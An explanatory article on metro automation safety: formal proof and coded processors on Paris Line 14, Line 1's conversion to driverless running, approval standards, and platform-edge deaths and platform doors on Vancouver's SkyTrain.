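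*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that after the proof was complete, engineers found no bugs in this software during functional, integration or on-site testing, and that none had come to light in service. The software was still at version 1.0 nine years after the line opened, according to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2007). This record excludes errors that the proof exposed, because engineers corrected them in the model before there was a finished program to test.

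The record is impressive, but the people reporting it had reasons to want the method to succeed. Lecomte and colleagues work for CLEARSY, which sells Atelier B, Dollé worked for the manufacturer, and RATP had backed B from early on. RATP did run its own checks. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, by Boulanger and Gallardo, describes how RATP's team for the fixed equipment listed the properties the software had to satisfy and the tests to run on the final version. Years without a reported bug are also too little operating time to demonstrate a failure rate as low as SIL 4 requires.

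### The coded processor

A correct program can still produce a wrong answer if the hardware corrupts a number in memory, and the electrical interference around trains makes this more likely. Météor's computers used the coded processor, a technique developed for SACEM, to detect such errors. Each number has a check code, and the processor works on the number and the code separately. If the two no longer match at the end of the calculation, an error has occurred.

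Call the number F and its check code C. With the letters changed slightly from Dollé's version, the rule is:

C = S + T − (2ᵏ × F mod A)

"Mod A" means the remainder after dividing by A, a fixed number. S is a signature that depends on the variable and the calculations it has been through. T is a date that changes with every cycle of the program.

For an example with small numbers, let A be 97, 2ᵏ be 16 and T be 5, and suppose the program has to add 7 m to a position of 20 m. The position has a signature of 11 and the distance has a signature of 30.

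- For the position, 16 × 20 is 320, which leaves a remainder of 29. The code is 11 + 5 − 29 = −13.
- For the distance, 16 × 7 is 112, which leaves a remainder of 15. The code is 30 + 5 − 15 = 20.
- The processor adds the numbers and gets 27. It also adds the codes, subtracting one date so that T counts only once, and gets −13 + 20 − 5 = 2.
- To check the result, 16 × 27 is 432, which leaves a remainder of 44. Adding the code gives 46.

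The expected answer is 11 + 30 + 5, also 46. It doesn't depend on where the train is, so a tool can work out the signature part from the source code before the program runs. If a fault changes 27 to 26, the check gives 30. If the processor mistakenly uses the distance from the previous cycle, when the date was 4, the check gives 45, even if the distance hasn't changed. Checking the date matters because an old position can look reasonable.

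With A at 97, about one random error in 97 would escape detection. Siemens used values of around 10¹⁴ for A and 2ᵏ, which reduces the chance to about one in 100 trillion. A separate fail-safe device makes the comparison at the end of each cycle and forces every output to its restrictive state if there is a mismatch. Chartier gives a theoretical rate of 10⁻¹² dangerous failures an hour for the coded processor alone and 10⁻⁹ once the transmission between train and track is included, so nearly all of the calculated risk comes from the transmission.

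The check also covers the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Dollé (2006), in *Vital Software*, says that the processor detects run-time errors caused by either a faulty compiler or failed hardware. The tool that predicts the signatures works from the source code independently of the compiler, so a mistake in one should produce a mismatch. This assumes that the two don't share a fault, which Dollé justifies by their separate development. The coded processor cannot detect a mistake in the source code itself. If the programmer wrote b ≤ c instead of b < c, the check would still pass as long as the computer executed b ≤ c correctly.

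### From a proved program to a safe railway

Several translations separate a written requirement from a train that brakes. Each needs its own check, and only one of the checks in the process Dollé describes is a mathematical proof.

| Translation | How engineers check it |
|---|---|
| Written specification to abstract B model | Reading the two side by side, and functional tests |
| Abstract model to detailed B model | Mathematical proof |
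| Detailed model to Ada | Two independent translation tools |
| Ada to the running program | Coded processor |

The written specification gets the weakest check. Siemens's testers worked from it and never from the formal specification, so that they could catch misreadings made in translating it into mathematics. But if the written specification omits a hazard, the model, the proof and the tests will probably omit it too. Abrial complained in *Formal Methods* (2007) that industrial requirement documents were usually either almost nonexistent or far too wordy, and that engineers had to rewrite them before serious modelling could start.

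B also covers only part of the software. It applies to code that runs from beginning to end without interruption, and it cannot directly express a deadline. Engineers get round this by assuming that the program starts at fixed intervals, which the hardware has to guarantee. The proof does not cover the low-level software that reads the inputs or supplies the track data.

The track data are a serious gap, since a correct program will still calculate the wrong braking point if its map has a set of points in the wrong place. Lecomte and colleagues recall that in the early 2000s, checking a line's data by hand took more than six months, because people had to compare some 100,000 items against 1,000 rules while the data kept changing. Engineers have since written such rules in the mathematical language of B, and a computer can check the data against them in minutes. Under one rule, every signal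 within an interlocking's territory must appear in that interlocking's list of signals. A surveying mistake that breaks none of the rules would still go undetected.

The proof assumes that the train's position report is accurate to within its margin and that the brakes deliver their guaranteed rate. Lecomte and colleagues say that software cannot meet SIL 4 by itself, even when developed with B, because the safety argument must also cover the ways the hardware can fail. Signalling mainly addresses collision and derailment, but RATP's list of feared events, in Chartier's version, also includes fire, panic, electrocution and falls.

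The invariant f ≤ L ≤ r does not include people on the track. Line 14 relies on its tunnel and platform screen doors to keep people away from the trains. If the platforms were open, the designers would also need the condition that nobody is within the train's stopping distance. They could easily write this condition in B, but people don't report their positions, so a detector would have to find them. The proof would then depend on the assumption that the detector never misses anyone, whatever they are wearing and however they got there, and nobody could prove that assumption in B.

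The closed track therefore simplified the problem before the mathematics began. The software had to keep apart only trains and known pieces of equipment, and every position was a number along a known route. But RATP also wanted trains with drivers and no automatic equipment to be able to run among the driverless ones, and such trains do not report where they are. One safety property that Chartier quotes is that only a train that has the equipment, has been located and is in automatic mode can have a target to run to. Allowing the unequipped trains meant writing down and proving more conditions, but the designers knew that these trains existed and where they could go.

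### Formal proof after Météor

Siemens adapted the Line 14 product for many other metros, according to Leuschel's *Programming in B* (2024). The Canarsie software had almost 270,000 lines of B and more than 80,000 proofs, nearly three times as many as Météor. Alstom, Siemens's main competitor in this work, also uses B. Lecomte and colleagues count more than 100 metros with Alstom's Urbalis 400 system, about a quarter of the market for communications-based train control (CBTC). The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, now recommends formal methods for the two highest safety levels, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025).

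RATP had installed 15 computer-based interlockings and five CBTC systems by 2017, according to *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017). Its engineers had also tried to extend proof to interlockings. Chartier describes how they broke collision and derailment down into 17 properties. One is that points must not move while a train is approaching them under a green signal. The engineers wanted to avoid repeating heavy tests at every site, since each has a different track layout.

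Engineers have also used proof to check the safety reasoning for the whole system, beyond the program itself. For New York's line 7 in 2012, they set out the argument that the signalling was safe, including its assumptions about equipment and operating procedures, and proved that the conclusion followed. Their models were a page or two each, and people who were not specialists in B could read them. Lecomte and colleagues report that all the new automatic lines in Paris use the same approach. It partly closes the gap at the top of the table, because assumptions such as the position margin now appear in the proof, where railway engineers can challenge them, but someone still has to check whether they are true.

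Outside railways, the method has spread less than its supporters expected. In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, companies adopt formal methods only when a standard or a customer requires them, as the customer did for Météor, or when they make some task about ten times faster. A European project, 4SECURail, calculated that the benefits of formal methods would be about five times their cost, though *Software is infrastructure* presents this figure as a projection.

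Dollé wrote in 2007 that no anomaly had appeared since Météor in software developed with both B and the coded processor. Lecomte and colleagues still reported no bugs in the Line 14 software in 2020. Siemens Mobility (2024) announced on 24 June that it had replaced the old Météor system with its newer CBTC system over six years, while the line carried passengers. Two days later, CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) praised more than 25 years of reliability and repeated an RATP manager's 1998 verdict that the software was "almost perfect the first time". The old system was in use for most of those years. The new one probably uses B too, since Dollé said that all of Siemens's safety software for automatic driving did, but its own record is short.

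A record without safety bugs is also little evidence of punctuality, because the invariant holds even if two trains never move. On 13 October 2026 a computer failure stopped trains on part of Lyon's driverless Line D from five in the morning, and the operator hoped to restore service at about eleven, according to Lyon Mag's *Lyon : le métro D à l'arrêt sur une partie de la ligne* (2026).

Line 14 is now 28 km long and still runs trains 85 seconds apart. RATP Dev (2024), the operator's subsidiary, describes the change of control system as a world first, made without major interruption to traffic. RATP chose the same Siemens system for Line 13 in August 2025, according to Siemens Mobility (2025). The engineers' task is different there because Line 13 was built for trains with drivers.

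## Paris Line 1 and Glasgow: taking drivers off existing lines

Before it turned to Line 13, RATP had already taken the drivers off two older lines, Line 1 and then Line 4. RATP Group dates the Line 4 conversion to 2023. Line 1 opened in 1900 and runs for 16.6 km across the centre of Paris. *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* (Churchill, 2012) reports that when RATP began studying the line's conversion in January 2003, no metro had attempted one without interrupting traffic. Gérald Churchill managed the project after three years in charge of Line 14. RATP's *Metro line 1* calls the result a world first, although Nuremberg had finished converting its U2 line, also with trains running, in January 2010.

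Line 1 had run at GoA2 since 1972, with automatic driving and a driver in the cab. Such drivers still play a key role in safety, and RATP had to find a replacement for each of their duties (International Railway Safety Council, *The Paris metro and automatic driving systems*, 2017).

Much of Line 1's equipment was due for renewal anyway. The signalling dated from 1956, the interlocking from 1964 and the control centre from 1967. Churchill writes that it was the only Paris line on which every component of the future automatic system had reached the end of its life. The trains dated only from 1997, but Line 4 could use them.

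| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2004 | RATP's board approves the project |
| September 2007 | Heavy construction begins |
| November 2008 | Crews install the first platform doors, on a disused stretch of platform |
| May 2010 | The first version of the new control centre is ready, for driven trains only |
| April 2011 | Crews finish the last platform doors, at Bastille |
| 8 July 2011 | Endurance tests of driverless trains begin |
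| 3 November 2011 | Eight driverless trains start carrying passengers among the driven ones |
| 16 February 2013 | The whole service becomes driverless |

### Platform doors

RATP installed the platform doors while every train still had a driver. Those trains could use the doors immediately, but driverless trains could not carry passengers until every station had them.

The platforms were a century old, and crews could work for only about three hours a night. RATP therefore chose half-height doors, which Japanese firms had recently developed. The Japanese doors were at most 1.2 m high, but RATP wanted 1.5 m. No manufacturer had a suitable product, so in 2006 RATP tried three types on Line 13 platforms.

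Crews had to strengthen and raise the Line 1 platforms before installing the platform doors, and each station closed for a weekend while the concrete dried. They then installed three doors a night, according to the trade magazine Rail Engineer. Railway Technology's *Paris launches driverless trains on Metro Line 1* gives 954 doors for 25 stations, or about 13 nights a station at that rate. The builders worked to the nearest centimetre and the Swiss door maker to the nearest millimetre, so RATP had the door maker add a bracket to take up the difference.

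The existing trains then needed antennas to open the platform doors, and their 1972 driving system stopped them less accurately than the new one would. RATP's engineers visited London's Jubilee line, where drivers already stopped at platform doors, and concluded that the doors could tolerate some stopping error. Rail Engineer reports that about one stop in 10,000 went wrong.

Platform doors keep people off the track, but they create a hazard on curved platforms. Because the sides of the train don't follow the curve, a passenger can be trapped between the closed train doors and the closed platform doors. A driver can look along the train for trapped passengers before leaving. For driverless trains, RATP fitted a bar on the track side of the platform doors wherever the space exceeded a set size, so that a trapped person could unlock the doors. It also fixed a step with rubber teeth 20 cm below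 the platform edge to stop people falling through the gap. The teeth bend if a train touches them.

Bastille station has tight curves at both ends, where the gaps between the train and the platform are very large. The authorities overseeing the project required a separate safety analysis for this station, and RATP added laser sensors to detect anyone in the gap.

### New signalling over the old

Siemens supplied the train control system, based on Line 14's. RATP added two functions, one for starting and stopping automatic service anywhere on the line and another for poor grip on the open-air section. Contractors laid the new signalling over the old because the line had to carry passengers the morning after each night's work. Engineers fitted the new equipment to one of the old trains and ran it at night to show that the two systems could work together.

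The control centre changed in stages too. Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012), a progress report to the region's transport authority, lists five versions of the centre's software. Two handled only trains with drivers, two handled a mix, and the last handled only driverless trains. Controllers could therefore learn the new centre with trains they already knew before they had to supervise driverless ones.

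To save time on the line, RATP made manufacturers test equipment on factory benches and then on a test track at Valenciennes, in northern France. Crews still carried out about 13,500 operations on site between autumn 2007 and November 2011. Besides the weekend closures, RATP shut parts of the line at 11 pm on some evenings and until 10 am on some Sundays. Churchill says 0.7% of passengers had to change their journey.

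### Fifteen months of mixed running

From November 2011 to February 2013, Line 1 ran both driverless and driven trains. A driverless train could not pass a red signal, so the old fixed blocks kept it out of any section occupied by a driven train. This protection limited capacity, and trains ran at least 105 seconds apart until the old fleet had gone.

Another danger arose at the termini, where drivers walked across the tracks to reach their trains and a driverless train might start moving beside them. RATP reserved certain sidings for driverless trains and divided each terminus into red zones, where nobody could walk, and green zones, where staff could. *AUTOMATISATION INTEGRALE DE LA LIGNE 1*, a study done within the project, simulated the mixed fleet's movements in these stations.

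RATP also had to make sure that a driverless train could not set off by itself before the final safety tests were complete. Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues (2012), in *Automation of Paris' oldest metro line*, call the fear of this "mad train syndrom" and note that they had to explain the solution to the operating staff. Engineers removed the safety locks on automatic movement one at a time. The system applied the emergency brakes in any situation it could not interpret, and controllers cut the power to the line if they were in doubt.

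Before opening, the complete system had trial runs equivalent to only one day of service, whereas Line 14 had six months of them. According to Île-de-France Mobilités' *Automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012), some faults would therefore appear only with passengers on board. Some trains stopped communicating, and others could no longer determine their position. The doors and obstacle-detection bars also had problems. Siemens's software needed patches, and a new version followed on 29 January 2012.

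This approach was tolerable only because a train with a problem could stop, so problems usually delayed passengers without endangering them. The delays were considerable. In November 2011 the line ran 79.1% of its planned peak trains. By the fourth week of January it ran 91.1%, close to its peak-hour performance in the three previous years. The project office found that the old system caused frequent short delays and the new one caused rare long ones, so passengers had both during mixed running.

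### What RATP paid and what it gained

The conversion cost about €600 million. Rail Engineer attributes €400 million to the new trains, €150 million to train control and telecommunications, and the rest to the platform doors. RATP would have had to renew the signalling in any case, so much of this was not the cost of removing drivers. Fourtune and colleagues expected to recover the additional investment within ten years, helped by a 30% fall in operating cost per car-kilometre.

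According to Siemens, trains can now run 85 seconds apart. In theory that raises the maximum from 34 to 42 trains an hour, or 24%, but Fourtune and colleagues expected peak capacity to rise by only about 10%. They also expected automation to reduce the share of service lost each year from 2.5% to less than 0.5%. These are the operator's forecasts, and they do not separate the effect of driverless trains from that of platform doors. People on the track and obstructed train doors had caused 72% of the line's delays, so platform doors should have improved punctuality even with drivers.

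Flexibility has more to do with running trains without drivers. On 9 January 2012, a failure on the parallel RER line A sent its passengers to Line 1. Between 8.15 pm and 10 pm, controllers ran 32 trains instead of the scheduled 16. Fourtune and colleagues say that an unscheduled increase in service used to take three months to arrange and could now take an hour.

### How a converted line gets approval

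Engineers begin with a list of hazards based on the driver's duties. Fourtune and colleagues report that the Line 1 project had to resolve more than 165 risks. For each hazard, engineers record how serious it could be, what prevents it and how they know the safeguard works.

Two European standards govern this work. EN 50126 sets out the process for a railway system from first concept to removal, including how to analyse risks and turn them into requirements. EN 50129 describes the safety case that developers of safety-related electronic signalling must produce. They must show that the equipment is safe both when it works correctly and when parts fail, and list the conditions that its users must respect. For example, if a signalling computer is safe only when technicians inspect its battery every year, the railway has to take on that inspection.

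People independent of the designers then assess the evidence. On Line 1, the French certification agency Certifer took part. RATP also hired an outside firm to examine the train control software, as CLEARSY's *Analysis of the safety critical software of the PARIS CBTC line 1* describes. The main approval came in September 2011 and the final one in November. French law requires a new or substantially altered urban railway to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing systems. Engineers call this rule GAME, from *globalement au moins équivalent*.

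EU Regulation 402/2013 sets out three ways to argue that a railway has controlled a hazard. It is aimed at main lines and generally does not cover metros, but metro engineers use much the same arguments.

A railway can follow a code of practice. If a recognised standard fully covers a hazard, complying with it is enough. For example, passengers can fall when a train brakes too sharply, so designers can keep within the braking rates in the European standard EN 13452-1.

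It can also compare the new system with one already in use. The older system must have a good safety record, still be acceptable under today's rules, and do a similar job in similar conditions. Line 14 was an obvious reference for Line 1 because they shared a supplier and many functions. But Line 14 was built for driverless trains and had no platforms like those at Bastille and no drivers walking among moving trains, so the comparison could not cover those hazards.

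In such cases, engineers estimate the risk explicitly. In an invented example, trains leave a line's curved platforms a million times a year, a person is in the gap on two of those occasions, and the sensor misses one person in 1,000. A train would then leave with someone trapped about once in 500 years. The engineers have to justify every number in such a calculation, including how often people get into the gap, and compare the result with a level of risk fixed in advance.

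Approval continues after a line opens because suppliers keep changing the software. STRMTG, France's technical safety service for guided transport, notes in *Attendus des services de l'Etat sur les modifications d'automatisme de conduite* (2025) that new automatic systems have gone through many changes after entering service. It adds that problems with them can affect safety as well as availability, and that the state wants to follow the changes.

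### "At least as good as" a driver

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, set a test close to the French one in its principles of July 2024. The system "as a whole" must do at least as well as one run by people, and where a technical system takes over a human task, it should perform that task at least as safely as a person would.

The two versions can lead to different conclusions. On a converted line, platform doors might prevent several deaths a year, while passengers in a stalled train wait ten minutes longer for help. The line would probably be safer overall than before, but worse at evacuation. RATP set itself the stricter target, which Fourtune and colleagues state as "better than the train driver in all fields". This required a complete analysis of the driver's safety tasks. The British principles are similarly strict about evacuation, which has to pass the test by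 itself.

Either test requires a measure of human performance. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) cites research that puts British passenger drivers' error rate for passing red signals at one in 43,000. It is harder to measure how often drivers notice a coat caught in a door or calm frightened passengers, because nobody records the occasions when things go well. The paper also points out that railways tend to judge safety by past accidents, which is of little use for a line that has not opened.

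### Glasgow and the British demands

The Glasgow Subway opened in 1896. Its operator, Strathclyde Partnership for Transport, has upgraded it with new trains, automated signalling, a new control centre and platform-edge barriers, changes similar to those on Paris Line 1. In July 2024 the Office of Rail and Road said the programme "aims to provide" the capability for unattended operation. Automated equipment does not by itself make a line unattended. The Docklands Light Railway (DLR), for example, still has staff aboard its trains.

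A line converting to driverless operation must meet the regulator's principles. The interlock that holds a train until it confirms that movement is safe applies when the train enters service, when it leaves a platform and whenever it restarts between stations. If the confirmation does not arrive within a set time, the operator must treat the train as failed and send help.

The doors may open only when the train has stopped in the right place with its brakes on. They must reopen if something obstructs them as they close. An interlock holds the train until the doors are locked, and not even a controller can override it. Without this rule, a controller with ten trains queuing behind a faulty door would be tempted to override the interlock.

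Detection at the platform must continue until the last part of the train has left. If a sensor detects an obstacle, the train makes an emergency stop and no other train may enter. With no driver to feel a derailment, the train must detect one itself, even in a depot, then brake automatically and alert the controllers so they can stop other trains from reaching it. If a passenger uses the alarm on an empty platform, the next train must enter slowly enough to stop for anything on the track.

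The regulator insists that a competent person record the cause of an alarm before the train moves again because some alarms are false. In the invented example above, two people a year get into the gap. If the sensor also gives one false alarm in every 2,000 departures, it produces 500 false alarms a year, or about 250 for each real one. A controller who has cleared the last 250 without finding anyone will expect the next to be false too. Having to write down the cause makes it harder to press the reset button without looking.

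Paris's red and green zones also have a British equivalent. In a depot shared by trains that can move by themselves and trains that can't, the operator must physically separate the two. Staff may approach a self-moving train only by authorised routes, and it must display a sign showing that it has been immobilised. Where a train passes from an unattended section of line to one with drivers, the railway needs equipment and rules for the handover.

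### Whether someone should stay on board

Removing the driver also removes the only employee on many metro trains. Hunter and colleagues interviewed eight current and former British railway workers, recruited with help from the train drivers' union ASLEF. The participants welcomed technology that would help drivers but saw little reason to remove them, and they did not think the industry was ready. They stressed how much a driver has to know. Learning a first route takes 13 to 18 months. Eight people recruited through a union cannot represent the whole workforce, and most of their experience was of main lines, whereas on a metro, knowledge of the route is among the easier things to program into a computer.

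Emergencies are a stronger argument for staff on board. *Étude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques* (2025), from the French safety service STRMTG, suggests that passengers in a stalled train may start to let themselves out after 10 or 15 minutes. An employee on the train could explain the delay and lead people out in the right direction. A controller can speak to passengers and watch them through cameras, but cannot physically guide them.

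Under agreements that RATP began signing with the unions in 2004, the 250 or so drivers could move to another line, retire, or retrain for jobs in stations and the control centre. RATP also put staff along the line. Rail Engineer describes mobile teams stationed every four or five stations, at least at first. By February 2012 Line 1 had 16 new line assistants and 42 operations supervisors to strengthen the teams that deal with incidents. Newly qualified supervisors had 144 days of training.

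Stations on Line 1 are about 700 m apart, so with teams spaced this way a stalled train would be at most 1.7 km from one. Walking that far takes about 20 minutes, which is too long by the French description. If the team can ride to the nearest station, it has to walk at most about 350 m through the tunnel, which takes about four minutes. The plan is therefore reasonable when one train fails and the others are running. It is weaker when the whole line loses power, whether through a fault or because controllers cut the current as a precaution, and several trains need the same team.

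The DLR avoids the problem by keeping an employee on every train, who can walk through the carriages. Several of the people Hunter and colleagues interviewed thought this GoA3 line was fully automated, and one called it the end goal of automation. On an ordinary day, requiring an attendant reduces flexibility less than it might seem, because the timetable is known in advance. But each of the extra trains of 9 January 2012 would have needed an attendant at short notice. The only attendant on a crowded train may also be far from where they are needed.

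The British principles leave this choice to the railway, provided that its evacuation plan passes the test.

### Conversions under way

Unlike Paris, Sydney closed its line to convert it. The old suburban railway to Bankstown shut in September 2024 and reopened on 30 October 2026, and driverless trains now run for 66 km from Bankstown to Tallawong. Xinhua's *New Sydney rail line opens to commuters* (2026) gives the cost as A$23 billion, up from an original estimate of A$11.5 billion, but this covers a larger project that includes new tunnels under the city and the harbour. Closing a line simplifies the engineering and avoids mixed running, but Sydney's passengers had to use replacement buses for two years.

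Madrid plans to start running driverless trains on Line 6 at the end of March 2027 and to keep the line open around the clock at weekends from the following quarter, according to Europa Press' *La automatizada L6 de Metro se estrenará a finales de marzo* (2026). In Paris, the existing automated lines run on rubber tyres. Line 13 will be the city's first automated line with steel wheels, according to Railway Gazette's *Paris metro Line 13 to be fully automated*.

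Bengaluru's Yellow and Pink lines are much newer, but they are moving to unattended service in a similar way. NYOOOZ's *Bengaluru's Pink and Yellow metro lines target driverless service in 2028* (2026) reports that the metro operator expects to finish the Yellow Line's software by December 2027 and begin trials in the first half of 2028, with the Pink Line following in the second half. Trains will carry passengers without an operator on board only after every platform has screen doors and the Commissioner of Metro Rail Safety has given clearance.

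## Vancouver and Shanghai: people at the platform edge

Unlike Bengaluru, Vancouver introduced driverless trains without platform doors. Its SkyTrain has run without drivers since 1985, and its platforms still have no doors, so passengers wait beside an open track, as on most older metros. Shanghai's Line 15 opened in January 2021 with both driverless trains and platform doors. People have died at the platform edge on both systems. In Vancouver, the usual danger is that someone gets onto the track in front of a train that cannot stop in time. Doors prevent most such deaths, but they can also catch a person or trap one in the space between the doors and the train.

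### How an intrusion alarm stops SkyTrain

SkyTrain has no driver to notice a person on the track, so it relies on sensors in the stations. McNeil Management Services' *SkyTrain Service Disruptions on July 17 and July 21, 2014* (2014), an independent review for the regional transport authority, TransLink, describes track-level pressure plates on the Expo Line (the oldest) and optical sensors on the Millennium Line. The separate Canada Line, opened in 2009, uses lasers and infrared sensors. According to Daily Hive's *Are glass sliding platform edge doors feasible for SkyTrain stations?* (2017), waving an umbrella past the yellow strip at the edge of a Canada Line platform is enough to trigger a spoken warning.

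On the two older lines, an alarm worked like this at the time of the review:

1. Something pressed on a plate or broke a beam.
2. A train approaching the station made an emergency stop, and the trains behind it stopped too.
3. The control centre sent a SkyTrain attendant, one of the staff who move around the system.
4. The attendant looked over the track and cleared the alarm, and only then could trains run through the station again.

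This took from 3 minutes to more than 15, depending mostly on how far away the attendant was. The review attributed about half of all delay events, and half of the delay time, to intrusion alarms.

It called most of these alarms "false", although the sensors had often detected something real, such as a bird or a windblown sheet of newspaper. The plates reacted to 10 pounds (4.5 kg) of pressure. A soft-drink can weighs much less than that, but a train passing over one could press it down hard enough to trigger an alarm. The plates were also old, and some raised alarms because they were wearing out.

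SkyTrain made the problem worse when it increased the sensitivity of its sensors for safety reasons. It used to have 275 to 300 intrusion alarms and almost 125 emergency stops a month. From November 2013, it had about 450 alarms and almost 275 emergency stops a month. Nearly every additional alarm therefore seems to have led to another emergency stop.

An emergency stop can hurt people. In June 2010 a can fell onto the track as a train was arriving, and Daily Hive reports that the sudden braking put three elderly women in hospital. In May of that year, SkyTrain recorded 231 intrusions. Rubbish caused 80 of them, and people who had jumped down to fetch something they had dropped caused ten. Those ten alarms were correct, even if nobody was hurt.

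Contact between a train and a person on the track is much rarer, with about eight cases a year between 2016 and 2025. If alarms continued at the 2014 rate of about 5,400 a year, there were roughly 700 alarms for every contact. McNeil Management Services warned that staff might have "Cry Wolf" syndrome. The review recommended newer laser or video detection, cameras along the platform edge, and enough staff to clear an alarm within about ten minutes. TransLink improved its platform cameras on the two older lines in 2021.

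### When the alarm works and the train still hits someone

On 21 March 2015 a man died at Scott Road station after deliberately entering the track in front of an arriving train. The safety investigation found that the detection system "operated as designed but could not stop the arriving train in time" (quoted in The Georgia Straight's *SkyTrain deaths examined*). On the evening of 13 November 2023 a man who had accidentally fallen from the platform at Surrey Central also died, although a track sensor activated as a train entered the station (Mackin, 2023, *Transit Police says Surrey SkyTrain death an accident*).

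On the braking assumptions used earlier, a train travelling at 40 km/h needs 84 m to stop, which is longer than SkyTrain's 80 m platforms. If someone falls 30 m in front of a train, it can stop in time only at about 22 km/h or less. Above that speed, even a perfect sensor could not stop the train in time, because it is already too close when the person reaches the track. The sensors can protect someone who falls well before the train arrives, without depending on anyone's attention.

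They also cover only the station area. In one case that theBreaker.news describes, a technician found broken power-collection equipment on a train. A control-centre employee then reviewed camera footage and saw that a train had hit someone at Metrotown station. Staff found the body near a set of points beyond the platform.

Passengers can also reach the track from a stopped train. At 4:38 pm on 17 July 2014, a failed circuit board in a control computer stopped every train on part of the system. The spare boards had the wrong connectors, so technicians eventually took one from a training simulator. The first attendant reached a train after 24 minutes. After about half an hour, passengers on some trains began opening the doors and walking along the guideway.

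Controllers could see on their displays that doors had been opened, but without cameras they couldn't tell whether anyone had got out. They had to assume that people had, so they cut the power, which also shut off the ventilation for passengers still on board. Under SkyTrain's rules, staff could drive only one train at a time by hand. It took two hours to get everyone off. Nobody was hurt, partly because the line has a walkway along its whole length.

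### Who has died on SkyTrain

The British Columbia Coroners Service recorded 109 deaths from all causes on SkyTrain and its tracks between 1987 and 23 November 2023. About 92 (84%) were suicides, about 16 (15%) were accidents, and the remaining 1% were undetermined. In one of the accidents, in 2003, a man with an undiagnosed heart condition collapsed and fell from the platform.

The figures for the two most recent complete years come from Technical Safety BC, the provincial regulator. Its *Annual State of Safety 2024* and *State of Safety 2025* count deaths from contact with trains on commuter lines, the category that covers SkyTrain. The totals combine suicides and accidents.

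| Year | Deaths | Source and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 9 | Coroner, all causes; the highest year recorded by late 2023 |
| 2014 | 4 | Coroner, all causes |
| 2020 | 7 | Coroner, all causes |
| 2021 | 7 | Coroner, all causes |
| 2022 | 2 | Coroner, all causes |
| 2023, to 23 November | 4 | Coroner, all causes |
| 2024 | 4 | Regulator, contact with commuter-line trains, any intent |
| 2025 | 7 | Regulator, contact with commuter-line trains, any intent |

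With so few deaths a year, a change from two to seven is weak evidence that the system is becoming more dangerous. In September 2026, TransLink and Technical Safety BC released a larger dataset covering every incident from 2016 to 2025 in which a person made physical contact with a train. *Report highlights need for SkyTrain safety supports* (Campbell, 2026) puts the total at 122. After adjusting for ridership, the two agencies found that the rate on the Expo and Millennium lines in 2023 to 2025 was double that of 2016 to 2019. The safety systems were "operating as designed" in all 122 cases.

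About 63% of the 122 contacts happened on the guideway, and 47% of those were fatal, which gives about 36 deaths in ten years. Applying the 47% to all 122 contacts would give 57 deaths, too many to fit the other records. The coroner's total rose by only about 34 between May 2015 and November 2023, and the regulator recorded 11 deaths in the following two calendar years.

Most of the contacts were unintentional (Holliday, 2026, *TransLink, Technical Safety B.C. share safety reminders after studying SkyTrain data*). This is compatible with the coroner's finding that most of the deaths were suicides. The remaining 37% of contacts happened on platforms and included people who stood too close to the edge or tried to hold a door open. These people usually survive.

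### Train doors in different places

Platform doors would keep people off the track and also stop most of the cans and newspapers that set off alarms. TransLink's main objection has been that the Expo and Millennium lines run four generations of train with different door spacing. The trains also differ in length. According to TransLink's *How we fit new, longer trains into SkyTrain stations built 40 years* (2026), the newest model, the Mark V, is 85 m long and extends past both ends of the platform.

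Door spacing is becoming less of an obstacle to platform doors as TransLink replaces its older trains. Daily Hive's *'Troubling' SkyTrain safety statistics renew focus on need for platform screen doors* reports that the last of the original Mark I cars should retire in 2027 or 2028 and the Mark II cars in the 2030s. The two remaining models differ only slightly in door spacing. TransLink is now reassessing platform doors as part of a study of track intrusion. In 2023 it expected the report in 2025, but by June 2025 it had moved the date to 2027, according to Global News' *Grieving B.C. mom wants SkyTrain barriers installed after son falls on track* (2025). The article followed the death of a 34-year-old man who had fallen backwards off a platform.

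Cost has also been an argument against platform doors. In 1994 SkyTrain estimated that barriers would cost between C$1.7 million and C$2.2 million a station, or as much as C$50 million for the whole system. A coroner who investigated a death in 2001 suggested a cheaper measure, keeping passengers off the platform until the train had stopped. This would be hard on a busy line. By 2014 SkyTrain was running a train every 108 seconds, and everyone waiting would have had to get through the gates and onto the train while it stood in the station.

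The 2014 review estimated that putting staff on every train would cost almost C$20 million a year. Attendants could have helped passengers in a stalled train, as they do on London's Docklands Light Railway, but they could have done little for someone who fell in front of a train.

### Separating doors from drivers

Driverless lines often have platform doors, so anyone comparing them with older metros can easily credit automation with lives that the doors saved. The best studies of doors avoid this problem because they cover railways whose trains still had drivers.

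In Hong Kong, Law and colleagues (2009) compared railway suicides before and after most underground platforms got doors. Suicides fell by about 60%, and the researchers found no significant shift to the platforms without doors. In Seoul, Chung and colleagues (2016) followed stations that got doors at different times and estimated that doors reduced suicide deaths by 89%. Ueda and colleagues (2015) studied half-height doors in the Tokyo area and estimated a reduction of 76%.

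Suicides at any one station are rare, so the last two estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, runs from 57% to 97% for Seoul and from 33% to 93% for Tokyo. Half-height doors are easier to climb over than full-height ones. If an operator first installed doors at stations that had just had an unusually bad year, deaths there would probably have fallen even without them. Suicides overall may also have fallen by less than suicides on the railway, because some people may have died elsewhere.

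Daily Hive cites a Hong Kong case study in which deaths and injuries from suicides and accidental falls together dropped by 75% after platform doors were installed, and the resulting service disruptions dropped by 69.4%. The article doesn't explain how the case study reached these figures, so they are weaker evidence than the academic research.

If platform doors worked as well in Vancouver as they did in Hong Kong and Seoul, having them from the start would have prevented between 55 and 82 of SkyTrain's roughly 92 suicides, and probably most of the accidental falls. Although this estimate is rough because it relies on results from other cities, it suggests that open platform edges have contributed to far more SkyTrain deaths than train control faults have. The 2014 review attributed no accidents to train control.

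There is no comparably good evidence on what happens when a metro removes its drivers without installing platform doors. SkyTrain never had drivers, so it has no earlier period for comparison. Paris Line 1 installed platform doors shortly before it removed its drivers, so any change in its accident record reflects both.

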